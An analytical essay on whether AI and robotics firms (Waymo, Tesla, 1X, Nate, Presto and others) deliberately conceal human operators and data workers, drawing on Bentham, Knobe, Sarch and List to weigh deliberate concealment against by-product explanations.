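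After the report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey promised a bill that would cover the helpers' location, qualifications and signal delays, and include reporting requirements. California's motor vehicle department acted first, updating its rules on 28 April in what the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant change since 2018. The department can now limit a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation, and it requires data on miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

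### Forty-three cars to one agent

The figures Waymo did publish in February 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much its agents could be doing. It had about 70 agents on duty and some 3,000 cars, which completed more than four million miles and 400,000 rides a week.

- 3,000 cars ÷ 70 agents = about 43 cars per agent
- 70 agents × 168 hours in a week = 11,760 agent-hours
- 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 = about 340 miles per agent-hour
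- 400,000 rides ÷ 11,760 = about 34 rides per agent-hour

These numbers rule out the theory that people are secretly driving the cars. At an average speed of 15 mph, 340 miles takes almost 23 hours to drive, so each agent would have to steer about 23 cars at once. Even three rides in an hour would be a lot for a human taxi driver.

But the numbers don't show that help is rare. Suppose each request takes an agent 20 seconds. If she is busy for half of each hour, she answers 90 requests an hour, which is one every four miles, or two to three per ride. If she is busy for 5 per cent of the hour, she answers nine, or about one for every four rides. Both cases fit everything Waymo has published, and the first is close to what The New York Times reported about Cruise. An outsider can't tell which is right without the figure that Waymo withheld.

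Keeping 70 agents on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about 300 people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays and illness.

The agents are only a small part of the workforce. In its letter, Waymo says that their number "pales in comparison" with the local jobs its service creates, and lists mechanics, electricians, security guards, test drivers and the "service specialists" who get cars ready for passengers. Waymo advertises its car to customers as one that drives itself. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed one of the people who prepare the cars, an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots who had found human faeces on a back seat, and worse. The article is openly hostile to Waymo, but taxis do get dirty. In an ordinary cab the driver usually deals with the mess, so a driverless one needs somebody else to do it.

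Waymo has grown since February, so the ratio of 43 cars to one agent may no longer hold. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, but nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026), so miles per agent overstate the service customers get. By August Waymo was expanding across 15 American cities, and its cars still encountered situations they had no script for (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). In November it stopped its freeway rides after a ban in California (AFP, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). New places and roads bring unfamiliar situations, which may increase the need for help even as the software improves.

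### Optimus behind the bar

Tesla, whose staff can drive its robotaxis remotely at low speed, also makes a humanoid robot called Optimus. At an event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, Optimus robots walked among the guests, served drinks and chatted. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd that such a robot would eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000 and could babysit children or mow a lawn. He did not say in his presentation that people were operating the robots. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Tesla staff had controlled many of the interactions remotely, although software controlled the walking.

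In one guest's video, the operator speaking through a robot says that a human is assisting it that day, but in another the operator avoids the question. If Tesla had planned a strict deception, it would presumably have told its operators what to say. Guests could ask whether a human was involved, but the far larger number of people who saw only clips of the evening could not. Human control was also more misleading here than in a research video, because Musk was describing a future product and its price to an audience that included investors.

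### NEO and its announced operators

1X, a Norwegian-American company, has been more open about its household robot, NEO. When it began taking orders in October 2025, it said that remote operators would do chores the software had not learned. Joanna Stern, who tried the robot for The Wall Street Journal that month, did not see it do anything autonomously. The terms were the same in July 2026, when *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) described a price of $20,000, or $499 a month, and deliveries to American homes planned for late that year. Operators would control the robot at first, which raised doubts about privacy.

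In late October the home robot NEO was on sale but still relied on an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) praises the robot's sensitive hands but says it needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

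A buyer who knows all this is paying for a robot and, for now, a person to work it. The operator works live and out of sight, but 1X has not hidden this from the buyer. 1X also gives up less by being honest than Nate, the shopping app, would have, because a stranger looking around someone's kitchen needs the owner's consent. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) explains that 1X wants to get robots into homes early to collect data and improve the software. An operator who loads a dishwasher is therefore also helping to train the software that would replace her. 1X has a strong reason to hurry, because if an operator costs $15 an hour, a $499 monthly fee covers about 33 hours of her time and leaves nothing for the robot.

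1X is not this open in all its publicity. 钟 cites a Wired interview saying that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a July 2026 video of NEO's hands. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), by the website Token Runner, covers ten videos from six robot makers, which the site checked on 28 October for a statement of whether the robot was acting alone. Three videos, all by the American company Figure, describe the robot as autonomous, one has partial labels and five have none. The site couldn't check the tenth, by 1X. This is a small sample, and a missing label doesn't prove that anyone was steering. 1X's post of its launch video on X had 69 million impressions, and its text did not say whether the robot was acting alone. Customers can learn about the operators before they pay, but most people who saw that post will never read the terms of sale.

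## The argument that concealment is deliberate

1X told NEO's buyers about its remote operators, but its launch post did not say whether the robot in the video was acting alone. Someone at 1X may have wanted viewers to think it was. Or the post's writer may have realised that many viewers would think so and not minded, or may not have considered it. If someone wanted viewers to be mistaken, the concealment was clearly deliberate. It is harder to classify if the writer foresaw the mistake and did not mind, and philosophers have argued about such cases for more than two centuries.

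### Five grades of intention

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) draws most of the distinctions needed to judge whether concealment is deliberate. Bentham takes the case of Sir Walter Tyrrel, who shot and killed William II of England on a stag hunt, and imagines several states of mind Tyrrel might have had. The same states of mind can be applied to a hypothetical founder who advertises a translation app without mentioning the people it relies on to correct its output.

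| Grade | Tyrrel | The founder |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Kills the king out of hatred | Enjoys fooling people and would do it for nothing |
| Means | Kills the king to rob him | Wants people to think the app is fully automatic so that they will buy it or invest in it |
| Accepted side effect | Shoots at a stag, knowing he is as likely to hit the king | Leaves the correctors out to keep the advertisement short, knowing customers will assume there are none |
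| Wilful ignorance | (Not among Bentham's cases) | Suspects that customers are mistaken and cancels the survey that would tell her |
| Unforeseen effect | Never thinks of the king, or sees no danger to him | Never wonders what customers assume |

Bentham calls Tyrrel's killing of the king "mediately" intentional if Tyrrel wants to rob him, and "obliquely" intentional if he is aiming at the stag. The difference is whether the prospect of the king's death helped move him to shoot. A robber would have had no reason to shoot if the arrow could not kill the king, whereas a hunter would have shot anyway. Similarly, if customers turned out not to care who corrects the translations, a founder who hid the correctors to win sales would lose her reason for doing so, but one who left them out of the advertisement only to save space would still leave them out.

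Concealment is fully deliberate when a company hides workers as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Hardly any company hides them as an end in itself, so the dispute is mostly about whether companies hide them to make money or whether the concealment is less than fully deliberate. A kind motive doesn't make it less deliberate. If Amazon hid the identities of Mechanical Turk's workers partly to protect them from discrimination, it had a good reason but still hid them on purpose.

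Most people do not use the word "intentional" as strictly as this. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. The chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care at all about the harm and just wants the profit. Of those who read this version, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Others read a version in which the programme would help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, and 77 per cent of them said that he did not help it intentionally. According to *The Knobe Effect*, other researchers have since found the same pattern with different stories, cultures and age groups.

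Readers may judge companies that hide workers in the same way. Those who think it wrong not to mention a badly paid labeller will be more likely to call the omission intentional than those who think it harmless, even if they agree on what everyone at the company knew and wanted. Knobe doesn't treat common usage as decisive. It is safer to ask which grade of intention the evidence supports and to argue about blame separately.

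Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, takes his definition of wilful ignorance from criminal law. A person is wilfully ignorant if they seriously suspect that something is true and deliberately fail to take reasonable steps to find out. Someone who meant to check but forgot would be careless, but not wilfully ignorant. In Sarch's example, the head of a car company suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never mention the subject again.

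Some of Mary Gray's colleagues at Microsoft Research come close to this definition, since they avoided learning who did their labelling for fear of finding bad conditions. But they were avoiding facts about the workers rather than about customers' beliefs, so their ignorance is poor evidence that Microsoft meant to mislead anyone. Sarch argues that courts may sometimes treat wilful ignorance as equivalent to knowledge, but that culpable ignorance alone never justifies treating someone as having acted on purpose. If he is right, evidence that a company avoided finding out what customers believed can show at most that it accepted their mistake as a side effect.

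### Whose intention counts

A founder, a designer, a copywriter and a lawyer may all work on one web page with different aims. When Irani designed Google's page for advertisers, she knew that it hid the human reviewers, but only whoever required her to hide them could say why.

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend. Anthony Quinton thought it could not, because saying that a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that its members do. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Such a group must have something that works as beliefs and something that works as goals, and be able to use the beliefs to pursue the goals. A company with a board and a chain of command can meet these conditions, unlike a crowd of pedestrians.

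List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, try to demystify this idea using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. Suppose a company's three directors agree to leave its human operators out of its advertising if customers assume there are no operators and correcting them would reduce sales. The directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Do customers assume there are no operators? | Would correcting them cost sales? | So leave the operators out? |
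|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows the majority on the two questions, it will leave the operators out in order to protect its sales. Yet two of its three directors, asked separately, would say that it had no such reason, so the company would have a purpose that most of its directors lack.

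Such cases are probably uncommon. To show that concealment was deliberate, it is usually enough to find one person who controls what the public or investors hear and who chose the concealment for its effect. Nate's founder would count if the prosecutors are right, even though most of his employees did not know what he was hiding. A junior copywriter who cuts a sentence about the human workers would not count, unless someone senior approved the cut for the same reason. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in their company ignorant, courts may treat the company itself as knowing the facts. So a marketing department's honest belief that the software does everything would not clear a company whose engineers deliberately avoided correcting that belief.

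A company can also be responsible for something that nobody intended. List discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, but the law held no individual responsible in proportion to the harm. List thinks a company itself can bear such responsibility, and this doesn't require that it intended the harm. Presto, which had no set process for checking its filings, could likewise be responsible for misleading investors without having planned to.

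List's conditions also make it doubtful that "the AI industry" can intend anything. The industry has no board and makes no decisions as a group, so a claim about its intentions can only be a claim about many separate companies.

### Who makes the argument

The case for deliberate concealment can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms know that people do the work.
2. They gain when others believe that software does it.
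3. They take steps that keep up this belief.
4. No other reason explains those steps well enough.
5. So they intend the concealment, at least as a means.

The writers who come closest to this argument don't set it out in full, and their conclusions differ in strength. The most complete version is in the conversation between Irani and Sengul-Jones, where Irani recalls a requirement to hide people and links this to the higher valuations of technology companies. At one panel she saw the head of a crowdsourcing company write "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook, and realised that a controversy could weaken his pitch for funding.

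Williams and Miceli write that using people to impersonate AI "is part of the business design of many start-ups", usually because venture capitalists press them to include technology in their products. This claim covers people who stand in for AI, such as those in Madagascar who watched supposedly intelligent security cameras, but not past labour such as labelling a training set.

In the University of Oxford interview *The hidden cost of AI*, Mark Graham, a professor of internet geography, calls AI companies "complicit in this subterfuge". He says they want to look like innovators rather than "the firms behind vast digital sweatshops". That is a motive, but being complicit in a false impression is a weaker charge than creating it. The stronger phrase "deliberately concealed" comes from the interview's introduction, not from his answers. Graham also thinks people can imagine the plantation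 worker behind a cup of coffee more easily than the worker behind an AI product, because AI appears to be automated.

Astra Taylor considers what workers believe about automation, as well as what customers believe. Her *The Automation Charade* (Logic Magazine, 2018) describes the American fast-food strikes of 2013, when a conservative think tank ran a full-page newspaper advertisement warning that higher wages would lead to automation. Ed Rensi, a former head of McDonald's, later presented its self-service kiosks as proof. In the company's video, Taylor saw customers entering their own orders while employees carried food to the tables. If workers think machines are about to replace them, they may settle for less pay, so an employer can gain from exaggerating automation even if no customer or investor cares about it.

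Taylor calls some fauxtomation a mere marketing ploy, such as an expensive oven that scans the barcodes on ready meals. She also describes a "more nefarious purpose", which is to reinforce the idea that unpaid work has no value and get people used to thinking that nobody will need them. The advertisement and Rensi's remarks show people using the threat of automation in a dispute over pay, but they don't show anyone hiding a worker to make the threat more convincing. The customers at the kiosks almost certainly knew that they were doing the typing themselves.

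The phrase "strategic secrecy" comes from BI Norwegian Business School's *How artificial is artificial intelligence, really?* (2022), an article about Gemma Newlands's research on AI services that organisations rent over the internet. It concludes that human effort is "kept hidden to generate increased funding and avoid uncomfortable questions", including questions about privacy. Newlands drew on existing literature and case studies, but the article infers this purpose from the benefits of secrecy and doesn't identify a company that decided to hide human work for these reasons. It also says secrecy may leave customers dissatisfied or bring trouble with consumer protection agencies, and a manager who weighed those risks might have chosen to be open.

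### Knowing about the workers

The easiest premise to support is that firms know people are doing the work, because someone on their staff has to arrange and pay for it. Harvard Business Review's *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain* describes tasks that companies advertise as AI-driven but pay people to do. Amazon was open about its part in this trade, and the New Statesman quotes the company's chief executive describing Mechanical Turk as "human-as-a-service".

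Subcontracting weakens the premise that companies know about this labour. Presto knew only roughly how much its supplier relied on people, and Amazon had to investigate before it could confirm a link to a factory two companies away. But both firms could have asked for the details they lacked. Graham's Fairwork project, which has scored almost 700 companies on their working conditions, plans to approach the best-known AI brands about workers further down their supply chains. The brands it contacts will find it harder to say they did not know about these workers.

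A more serious gap is that a firm may know about its workers without realising that its customers don't. An engineer who writes instructions for labellers might assume that everyone has heard of labelling. She can't intend to keep customers in a false belief that she doesn't know they hold. A Presto executive's warning that "automation rate" would imply that nobody was supervising is therefore one of the most useful documents in the known cases, because it shows that someone at the company had thought about what customers would conclude. BI Norwegian Business School notes that clients who rent AI often have to contribute their own labour to make it work, so some business customers must have some idea that it needs people.

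### Gaining from the belief

The evidence that firms gain from concealing human labour is mixed. Buell and Norton's participants often valued a service more when they could see effort, and investors have paid high prices for companies such as Scale AI that openly sell human work. However, intention depends on what a manager expects, so a founder who wrongly thinks that disclosing this labour would ruin her next funding round has the same motive to conceal it as one who is right.

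But a motive doesn't prove an intention to hide anything, because people can get what they want without doing anything to bring it about. Bentham supposes that you mean to run at a man and push him down, but someone else pushes him of his own accord before you do anything. You may be pleased, but you didn't intentionally push him. AI companies may sometimes be in this position, profiting from customers' false belief that their products are autonomous without having caused it. Films were showing self-sufficient machines long before most of these companies existed, and Taylor herself partly blames "our general lack of curiosity" about how online services work.

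The note that Irani saw is good evidence that one executive wanted to keep something quiet, but exactly what is less clear. His company sold access to a crowd of workers, so he could hardly have hidden their existence from investors, but he may have wanted to avoid discussion of their pay.

### Taking steps to keep up the belief

Concealment is easier to call deliberate when a company puts an operator where the audience can't see him than when it merely leaves something out. Williams and Miceli give the example of Amazon's delivery drivers, who work for outside firms in vans fitted with cameras that detect yawning and other lapses. The recordings also help to train the cameras' AI, but neither the drivers' job descriptions nor the camera company's consent forms describe them as training it. Somebody wrote those forms and left this out, but may have been thinking only about getting permission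 to film.

Some firms had reasons to keep outsiders away from their workers but did not do so. In NU-Q Views' *Behind the Screen*, Graham recalls that a Kenyan company that marketed its services as ethical AI gave his team full access, and that what they found was "shocking and distressing". Its managers may have believed their own marketing. Irani helped to build Turkopticon, a website that lets workers rate the people who hire them. The head of a Silicon Valley crowdsourcing company advertised it to his company's workers, and he thought it would "level the playing field". The company turned out to pay rather badly, and its workers later sued.

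### Ruling out other reasons

The argument's weakest claim is that no other reason explains the steps well enough. Almost every step has a possible innocent explanation. Non-disclosure agreements protect clients' unreleased products and users' private messages. A vague sentence on a web page may follow a house style. Solon reports in *The Rise of 'Pseudo-AI'* that some start-ups found it cheaper and easier to have people behave like robots than to make machines behave like people.

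An innocent explanation has to account for the particular thing the company concealed, and some of these are good explanations of something else. Saving money explains why a start-up uses people, but not why it doesn't tell its customers. Protecting a client's trade secrets could explain a rule against naming the client, but not a rule that stops workers from saying they label data for a living.

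The philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning suggests a further test of whether concealment is deliberate. Someone who intends a result checks whether it is happening and adjusts when it isn't, while someone who merely foresees it does neither. Nate's alleged "VIP" list of potential investors looks like this kind of checking. A company that left its labellers off its website and did nothing when newspapers wrote about them would seem not to mind much who knew.

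The premise also requires more than critics need to prove, since people often act for two reasons at once. Bentham calls a result "concurrently" intentional when the prospect of some other result also influenced the person. Suppose a director approves an NDA because it will protect a client's prototype and also keep the labellers out of the newspapers. Protecting the prototype would be reason enough, but he also intends to keep the labellers out of the news. Critics therefore have to show only that concealment was one of the reasons. This standard is fairer but often harder to meet, because a company with a sufficient innocent reason never has to mention the other.

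A convincing argument that one firm deliberately hid its workers does not show that other firms did. The known cases came to light because a regulator sued, an insider talked or a researcher had unusual access. They exclude companies that hid their workers successfully and many that had nothing to hide, since few people would have written about the latter. Counting the known cases therefore cannot show whether deliberate concealment is common.

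### What would count as evidence of intent

Critics don't need a company's admission to argue that it deliberately conceals human labour. In 2011 the US Supreme Court decided *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case in which Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a French firm's deep fryer for an American client. Pentalpha copied a model made for sale abroad, which carried no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to look for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the French firm's patent before the client was sued. The Court held that a jury could still find that Pentalpha had believed a patent very likely existed and had taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

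The Court gave particular weight to Pentalpha's silence towards its own lawyer, since a company that wanted to know about patents would have told him which product to look up. It also held that indifference to a known risk does not amount to wilful ignorance, which would make wilful ignorance hard to prove from a company's silence alone.

Evidence about hidden labour can be more direct than this. Four kinds would be particularly useful:

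- An instruction to hide the workers shows that somebody wanted them out of sight, though it may not show why.
- A false explanation to someone who asks is hard to put down to habit, because the question has brought the matter to the speaker's attention. He may still be repeating what a colleague told him.
- Restricted internal figures on how much of the work people do show that the company measured it and thought it sensitive. But companies restrict access to many ordinary figures too.
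- A refusal to disclose something when disclosure would cost nothing removes most innocent reasons. The company must already have the information, and publishing it must not help rivals or expose anyone's private details.

The table grades the best-known cases by this evidence.

| Case | Direct evidence | Main reason for doubt | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Orders to keep the automation rate secret, a restricted dashboard, a false answer to an investor | The founder denies the charges | Concealment as a means to funding, if the allegations are true |
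| Google's page for advertisers | A requirement to hide the reviewers | It rests on one designer's memory, with no stated reason | Deliberate hiding for an unknown purpose |
| Clients of Bangladeshi freelancers | Offers of extra money for anonymity | Many of the jobs had nothing to do with AI | Deliberate hiding, perhaps only to take credit |
| Presto | Misleading filings that continued after internal warnings | The SEC did not have to decide whether anyone meant to mislead | An accepted side effect at least, among those who knew |
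| Seven driverless-vehicle companies | Refusals to say how often people help | Rivals could use the figures, and all seven confirmed that people help | Deliberate withholding of the amount of help, but not of its existence |
| AllDone | None | Executives spoke freely about the contractors | A side effect, foreseen or not |

Only the Nate case has several kinds of direct evidence, and its facts are still disputed. Nate's workers, like Google's reviewers and Presto's order-takers, stood in for the AI. None of these cases includes an instruction not to disclose the people who rank a chatbot's answers. Several developers publish little about those people, but a company would also score low on transparency if nobody there had written the information down.

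A better test would be to ask each developer for the lowest hourly rate its contractors may pay. The answer would tell rivals little, because contractors often print their rates in job advertisements, and it would not harm any worker's privacy. A developer that has set no minimum could say so. If a developer knew the figure but refused to give it, trade secrecy would be a much less convincing excuse than it was for the driverless-vehicle companies.

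## The argument that concealment is a by-product

A developer that refuses to reveal its contractors' lowest hourly rate has at least heard the question. Other companies may leave workers out of their publicity without ever having thought about it. The argument that the omission is a by-product runs like this:

1. Nearly all products leave out the people who made them.
2. Outsourcing and layers of software hide AI's workers even from the engineers who use their work.
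3. The people who make a product often think much of the work too minor to mention.
4. Many companies disclose the work to anyone who looks for it.
5. So workers would go unmentioned even if nobody wanted to hide them.

The by-product argument doesn't rule out deliberate concealment, but it makes silence weak evidence of it. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 AI companies hide workers on purpose. All 300 leave the workers off their websites, as do 630 of the other 700. A silent company then has a 32 per cent chance of being a deliberate concealer, barely above the 30 per cent rate among all companies. Now suppose that 60 of the deliberate concealers, but only seven of the others, give a false answer when asked who does the work. A false answer raises the chance to about 90 per cent. The by-product argument therefore applies to ordinary silence, not to a founder who lied to an investor.

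### Work that nobody displays

The finished-product norm leaves out the makers of bread and bicycles as well as those of chatbots. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, finds hidden work within every job too. He calls it "inconspicuous production", a term the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman used in 1970 for the routine chores that a job requires and nobody shows off. A lawyer, for example, appears before a judge but also spends hours putting papers in files. Data workers also have such chores. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) cites a study in which Mechanical Turk workers spent nearly a third of their time on invisible tasks. If every occupation includes hidden work, its presence behind an AI product needs no special explanation.

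Casilli doesn't draw that conclusion. He thinks invisibility results from "specific actions and methods implemented by social actors". But people's actions can have results that none of them wanted, such as traffic jams.

A better objection is that companies are selective about what they mention. Casilli notes that accounts of large language models emphasise the algorithms and the number of parameters (the model's numerical settings) and neglect the people who did the small tasks. A norm against mentioning makers can't explain why some makers get more attention than others. Differences in status might explain it, and they don't require a deliberate plan to conceal the work either.

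Habit is a less convincing explanation for the behaviour of companies that rent out AI services. Gemma Newlands found in *Lifting the curtain* (2021) that these vendors regularly kept human work out of sight when they could do it backstage, but had to "lift the curtain" and talk about the limits of AI when they needed a client's help to train the system. This may be innocent, since a client who has to do some of the work needs to know about it. Still, the vendors' openness followed their commercial interests more closely than one would expect from a general custom of silence.

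### "Never really met these people"

Mary Gray's colleagues at Microsoft Research often couldn't say who labelled their data. In a talk at Data & Society, a research institute, she described roughly three kinds of answer. Some engineers had "never really met these people" and thought the beauty of the technology was that they didn't have to. Others had noticed that the technology kept them at a distance from the workers. A third group weren't sure they wanted to know.

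An engineer's contact with any one worker might last a few minutes before he moved on to another project, so nobody had to lie to him to keep him ignorant. Casilli notes that Star and Strauss had described this effect in 1999, in which a large networked system changes who does a task and leaves the impression that a machine is doing it.

But the engineers Gray spoke to knew that people did the work, even if they didn't know who those people were or how they lived. Their ignorance can explain why a company's website has no profile of a labeller in Nairobi, but not why it fails to say that labellers exist. Gray was also recalling conversations rather than reporting survey results, and research engineers don't usually write the advertisements.

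Clients' ignorance of data work can also be deliberate. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) examines data work on three platforms in Venezuela and at an Argentine outsourcing company it calls Alamo. Alamo sent its clients a monthly report on the work and the problems that came up. One of its analysts said that some clients insisted on receiving the report but never looked at it. These clients could have learned more about the work by reading it.

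They may simply have been busy. Ignorance is arranged only if somebody chooses a set-up partly because it keeps unwelcome facts away. A manager who hires the cheapest contractor and never hears about its workers again has not done this, but one who strikes out a clause requiring the contractor to report wages, to avoid having to answer questions about them, has. Both managers could end up signing the same contract, so an outsider would need the earlier drafts or a witness to tell them apart. Gray's third group wished not to know, but nothing in her account suggests that they had designed the system that kept them from knowing.

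### Overlooking a friend's work

The engineers in the robotics laboratory thought their repairs too ordinary to mention to outsiders, but they also stood to gain from a robot that looked capable, so their case is imperfect evidence that concealment is a by-product. *Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016) describes a clearer case. Irani and Silberman were trying to make workers more visible, and ran Turkopticon, a website where Mechanical Turk workers reviewed employers. Their server was often slow, and in 2013 they discovered that a worker called Miku had been keeping a copy of the site online for use when it lagged. Many workers already knew about the copy. Irani and Silberman had every reason to credit Miku, but they had not known about the work.

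Maintenance is easy to miss because users notice it mainly when it stops. Engineers may also like the idea of a machine that needs nobody. Just Tech's essay on the laboratory suggests that many of them reproduce this idea willingly because their professional identities depend on a vision of technology that transforms the world. If so, they are acting out of a kind of vanity rather than a plan to deceive.

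The by-product explanation works for repairs, server maintenance and perhaps the labelling of one picture among millions, but not for Presto's order-takers, who typed in most or all of the orders. Anyone who watched the system for an hour would have known that the order-takers' work was the main part of the service.

### Disclosure that customers don't read

*Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* offers a useful test of disclosure, under which work is invisible if information about it does not exist, is not shared, cannot be reached or cannot be understood. Suppose a chatbot developer publishes a technical paper saying that it used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone can download the paper, but a customer who doesn't know the phrase has no reason to open it and wouldn't learn from it that people ranked the chatbot's answers.

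Advertising human workers reaches more people, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will know about them either. Builder.ai had promoted its human developers for years before many people online came to believe that it had kept them secret.

A company that publishes the facts anywhere isn't trying to keep them from everyone, but it may still hope that customers won't notice. A careful lawyer might recommend putting them on an obscure policy page because this protects the company without changing what buyers think. Where the company puts the information is therefore better evidence of intent than whether it has published it. If a sentence about human reviewers appears in the privacy policy but somebody has deleted it from the home page, the deletion needs explaining.

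A company could test whether its disclosure works, at little cost, by asking a hundred customers whether people do any part of the job. A firm that relies on its policy page as a defence but has never checked whether anyone understands it has shown only that the information is available.

The by-product argument is strongest when the labour is in the past and the company simply doesn't mention it. Distance, habit and modesty can explain why a chatbot's page leaves out the people who ranked its answers. They explain a hidden operator much less well, because somebody has to hire, train and schedule that operator while the customer believes that software is answering.

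### How silence can spread without a plan

A position between the two arguments is that perhaps no founder decides to hide the workers, but investors fund companies that look autonomous and other companies copy them. The economist Armen Alchian similarly argued in 1950 that a market can favour firms that happen to do what is profitable, whether or not anyone in them worked out that it was.

In a hypothetical market, 100 start-ups all depend on human operators. Half mention the operators on their websites and half don't, purely as a matter of taste. Investors fund 20 per cent of the start-ups that mention operators and 40 per cent of those that don't. The next 100 founders each copy the website of a funded company, chosen at random, and the process repeats.

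| Generation | Mention their operators | Don't mention them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 11 | 89 |
| 5 | 6 | 94 |

By the fifth generation, almost no company mentions the human labour in its product, although nobody set out to mislead customers. The investors wanted a good return, and the founders wanted a website that looked professional.

The conclusion here depends entirely on the invented funding rates, and there is little evidence of a real funding gap between companies that disclose their workers and companies that don't. Irani claims that investors value technology companies above labour companies, which would produce such a gap. Just Tech's essay similarly says that when autonomous machines gain attention, money tends to go to more machines and not to the people who make them look autonomous. Neither source compares the funding of the two groups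 of companies.

Such a comparison is possible, because the three explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | A company's wording over time | Silence and funding |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate concealment | Workers disappear from it before a launch or a pitch | The company expects silence to bring in money |
| By-product of habit and distance | Changes for unrelated reasons | No connection |
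| Selection by investors | Changes for unrelated reasons | Silent companies raise more, whether or not they know why |

A researcher could test the selection explanation by comparing archived company websites with the dates of funding rounds. If companies remove mentions of their workers shortly before they meet investors, selection does not fully explain the concealment. If hardly any company changes its wording but those that don't mention workers keep getting funded, searching for incriminating emails will mostly turn up nothing, because the founders were sincere.

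The selection account also predicts that companies will advertise human work where buyers want it, as labelling suppliers do. Deliberate concealment can explain this just as well, since a company that hides workers for gain would also show them off for gain. Newlands's vendors fit the selection account less well, because they had to keep up the hype about AI while explaining its ordinary limitations to the clients whose help they needed. Competition can explain why companies that don't mention their workers survive, but it doesn't readily explain why one company tells people different things depending on what it needs from them.

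Concealment that spreads through selection tends to become deliberate once founders notice why it works. A founder who copies a rival's home page because it looks smart isn't trying to hide anyone. If he copies it because he has noticed that investors lose interest when they hear about human operators, he is using concealment to keep their interest, even though he didn't invent the method.

### After the newspapers report it

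In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan employees of Sama earned less than $2 an hour for sorting disturbing material to help train ChatGPT's systems. Many similar reports followed. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The Unmagical World of AI* credits researchers and journalists with drawing growing attention to data workers' existence and conditions.

Once newspapers report a product's human workers as a revelation, the company can no longer say it never considered what customers believed. If the people who control its publicity have read the reports and could easily add a sentence about the workers but don't, the concealment is at least a side effect they accept. It isn't necessarily a means to an end, because they may be omitting the workers to save space or because the previous version of the page left them out.

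OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 came out more than two and a half years after Time's report, and it mentions "human trainers" only in a list of data sources. It is very hard to believe that nobody at OpenAI knew by then that the subject interested the public. Whoever wrote the card may have been following the format of earlier ones, so the omission looks more clearly like the company's choice than the writer's. It is fairer to judge a company by the next version of a document than by whether it revises the current one as soon as a story breaks.

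Exposure makes a company's silence more knowing, but it also makes that silence less misleading as more people learn about the workers. Gray told her audience that two years earlier the phrase "content moderator" would have got blank looks, and then asked how many of them knew what it meant. However, people who attend a talk on hidden labour are not typical customers. If most chatbot users knew about rankers, failing to mention them would mislead few people. Until then, a company that keeps quiet after the news reports is relying on few of its customers having read them.

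### Invisible to whom?

A labeller's work is visible to her, her family and her supervisor, but not to a customer, who is often in a richer country. Calling the work "invisible" treats that customer's view as everyone's. This is why Noopur Raval, who has studied technology workers in South Asia, asks for whom the work is invisible. Casilli reports her criticism that the traditional idea of invisible work is Western-centric and oversimplifies power relations. Avle and Fox write in *Tech Labor*, the 2021 article that introduced her essay, that she also asks whom the talk about visibility serves.

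Her question complicates both sides of the dispute about intent. If customers, investors and engineers each fail to see this labour for different reasons, there is no single explanation for why it is hidden. A company might deliberately mislead investors about its operators, while its customers overlook them simply because they are not interested.

Raval also asks what workers gain from being seen. In a passage that Miceli and Posada quote, she asks whether the sympathy of people in rich countries provides "meaningful paths to action" for workers in poorer ones. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) reviews the large body of research on invisible labour and asks what purpose studying it serves. Miceli and Posada propose reversing the effort by making the rest of the supply chain visible to workers. Alamo's employees told them they wished they knew more about the clients and their products.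 In Latin America, many data workers with limited English had signed contracts and non-disclosure agreements written in English, so they may have agreed to secrecy terms they couldn't fully read.

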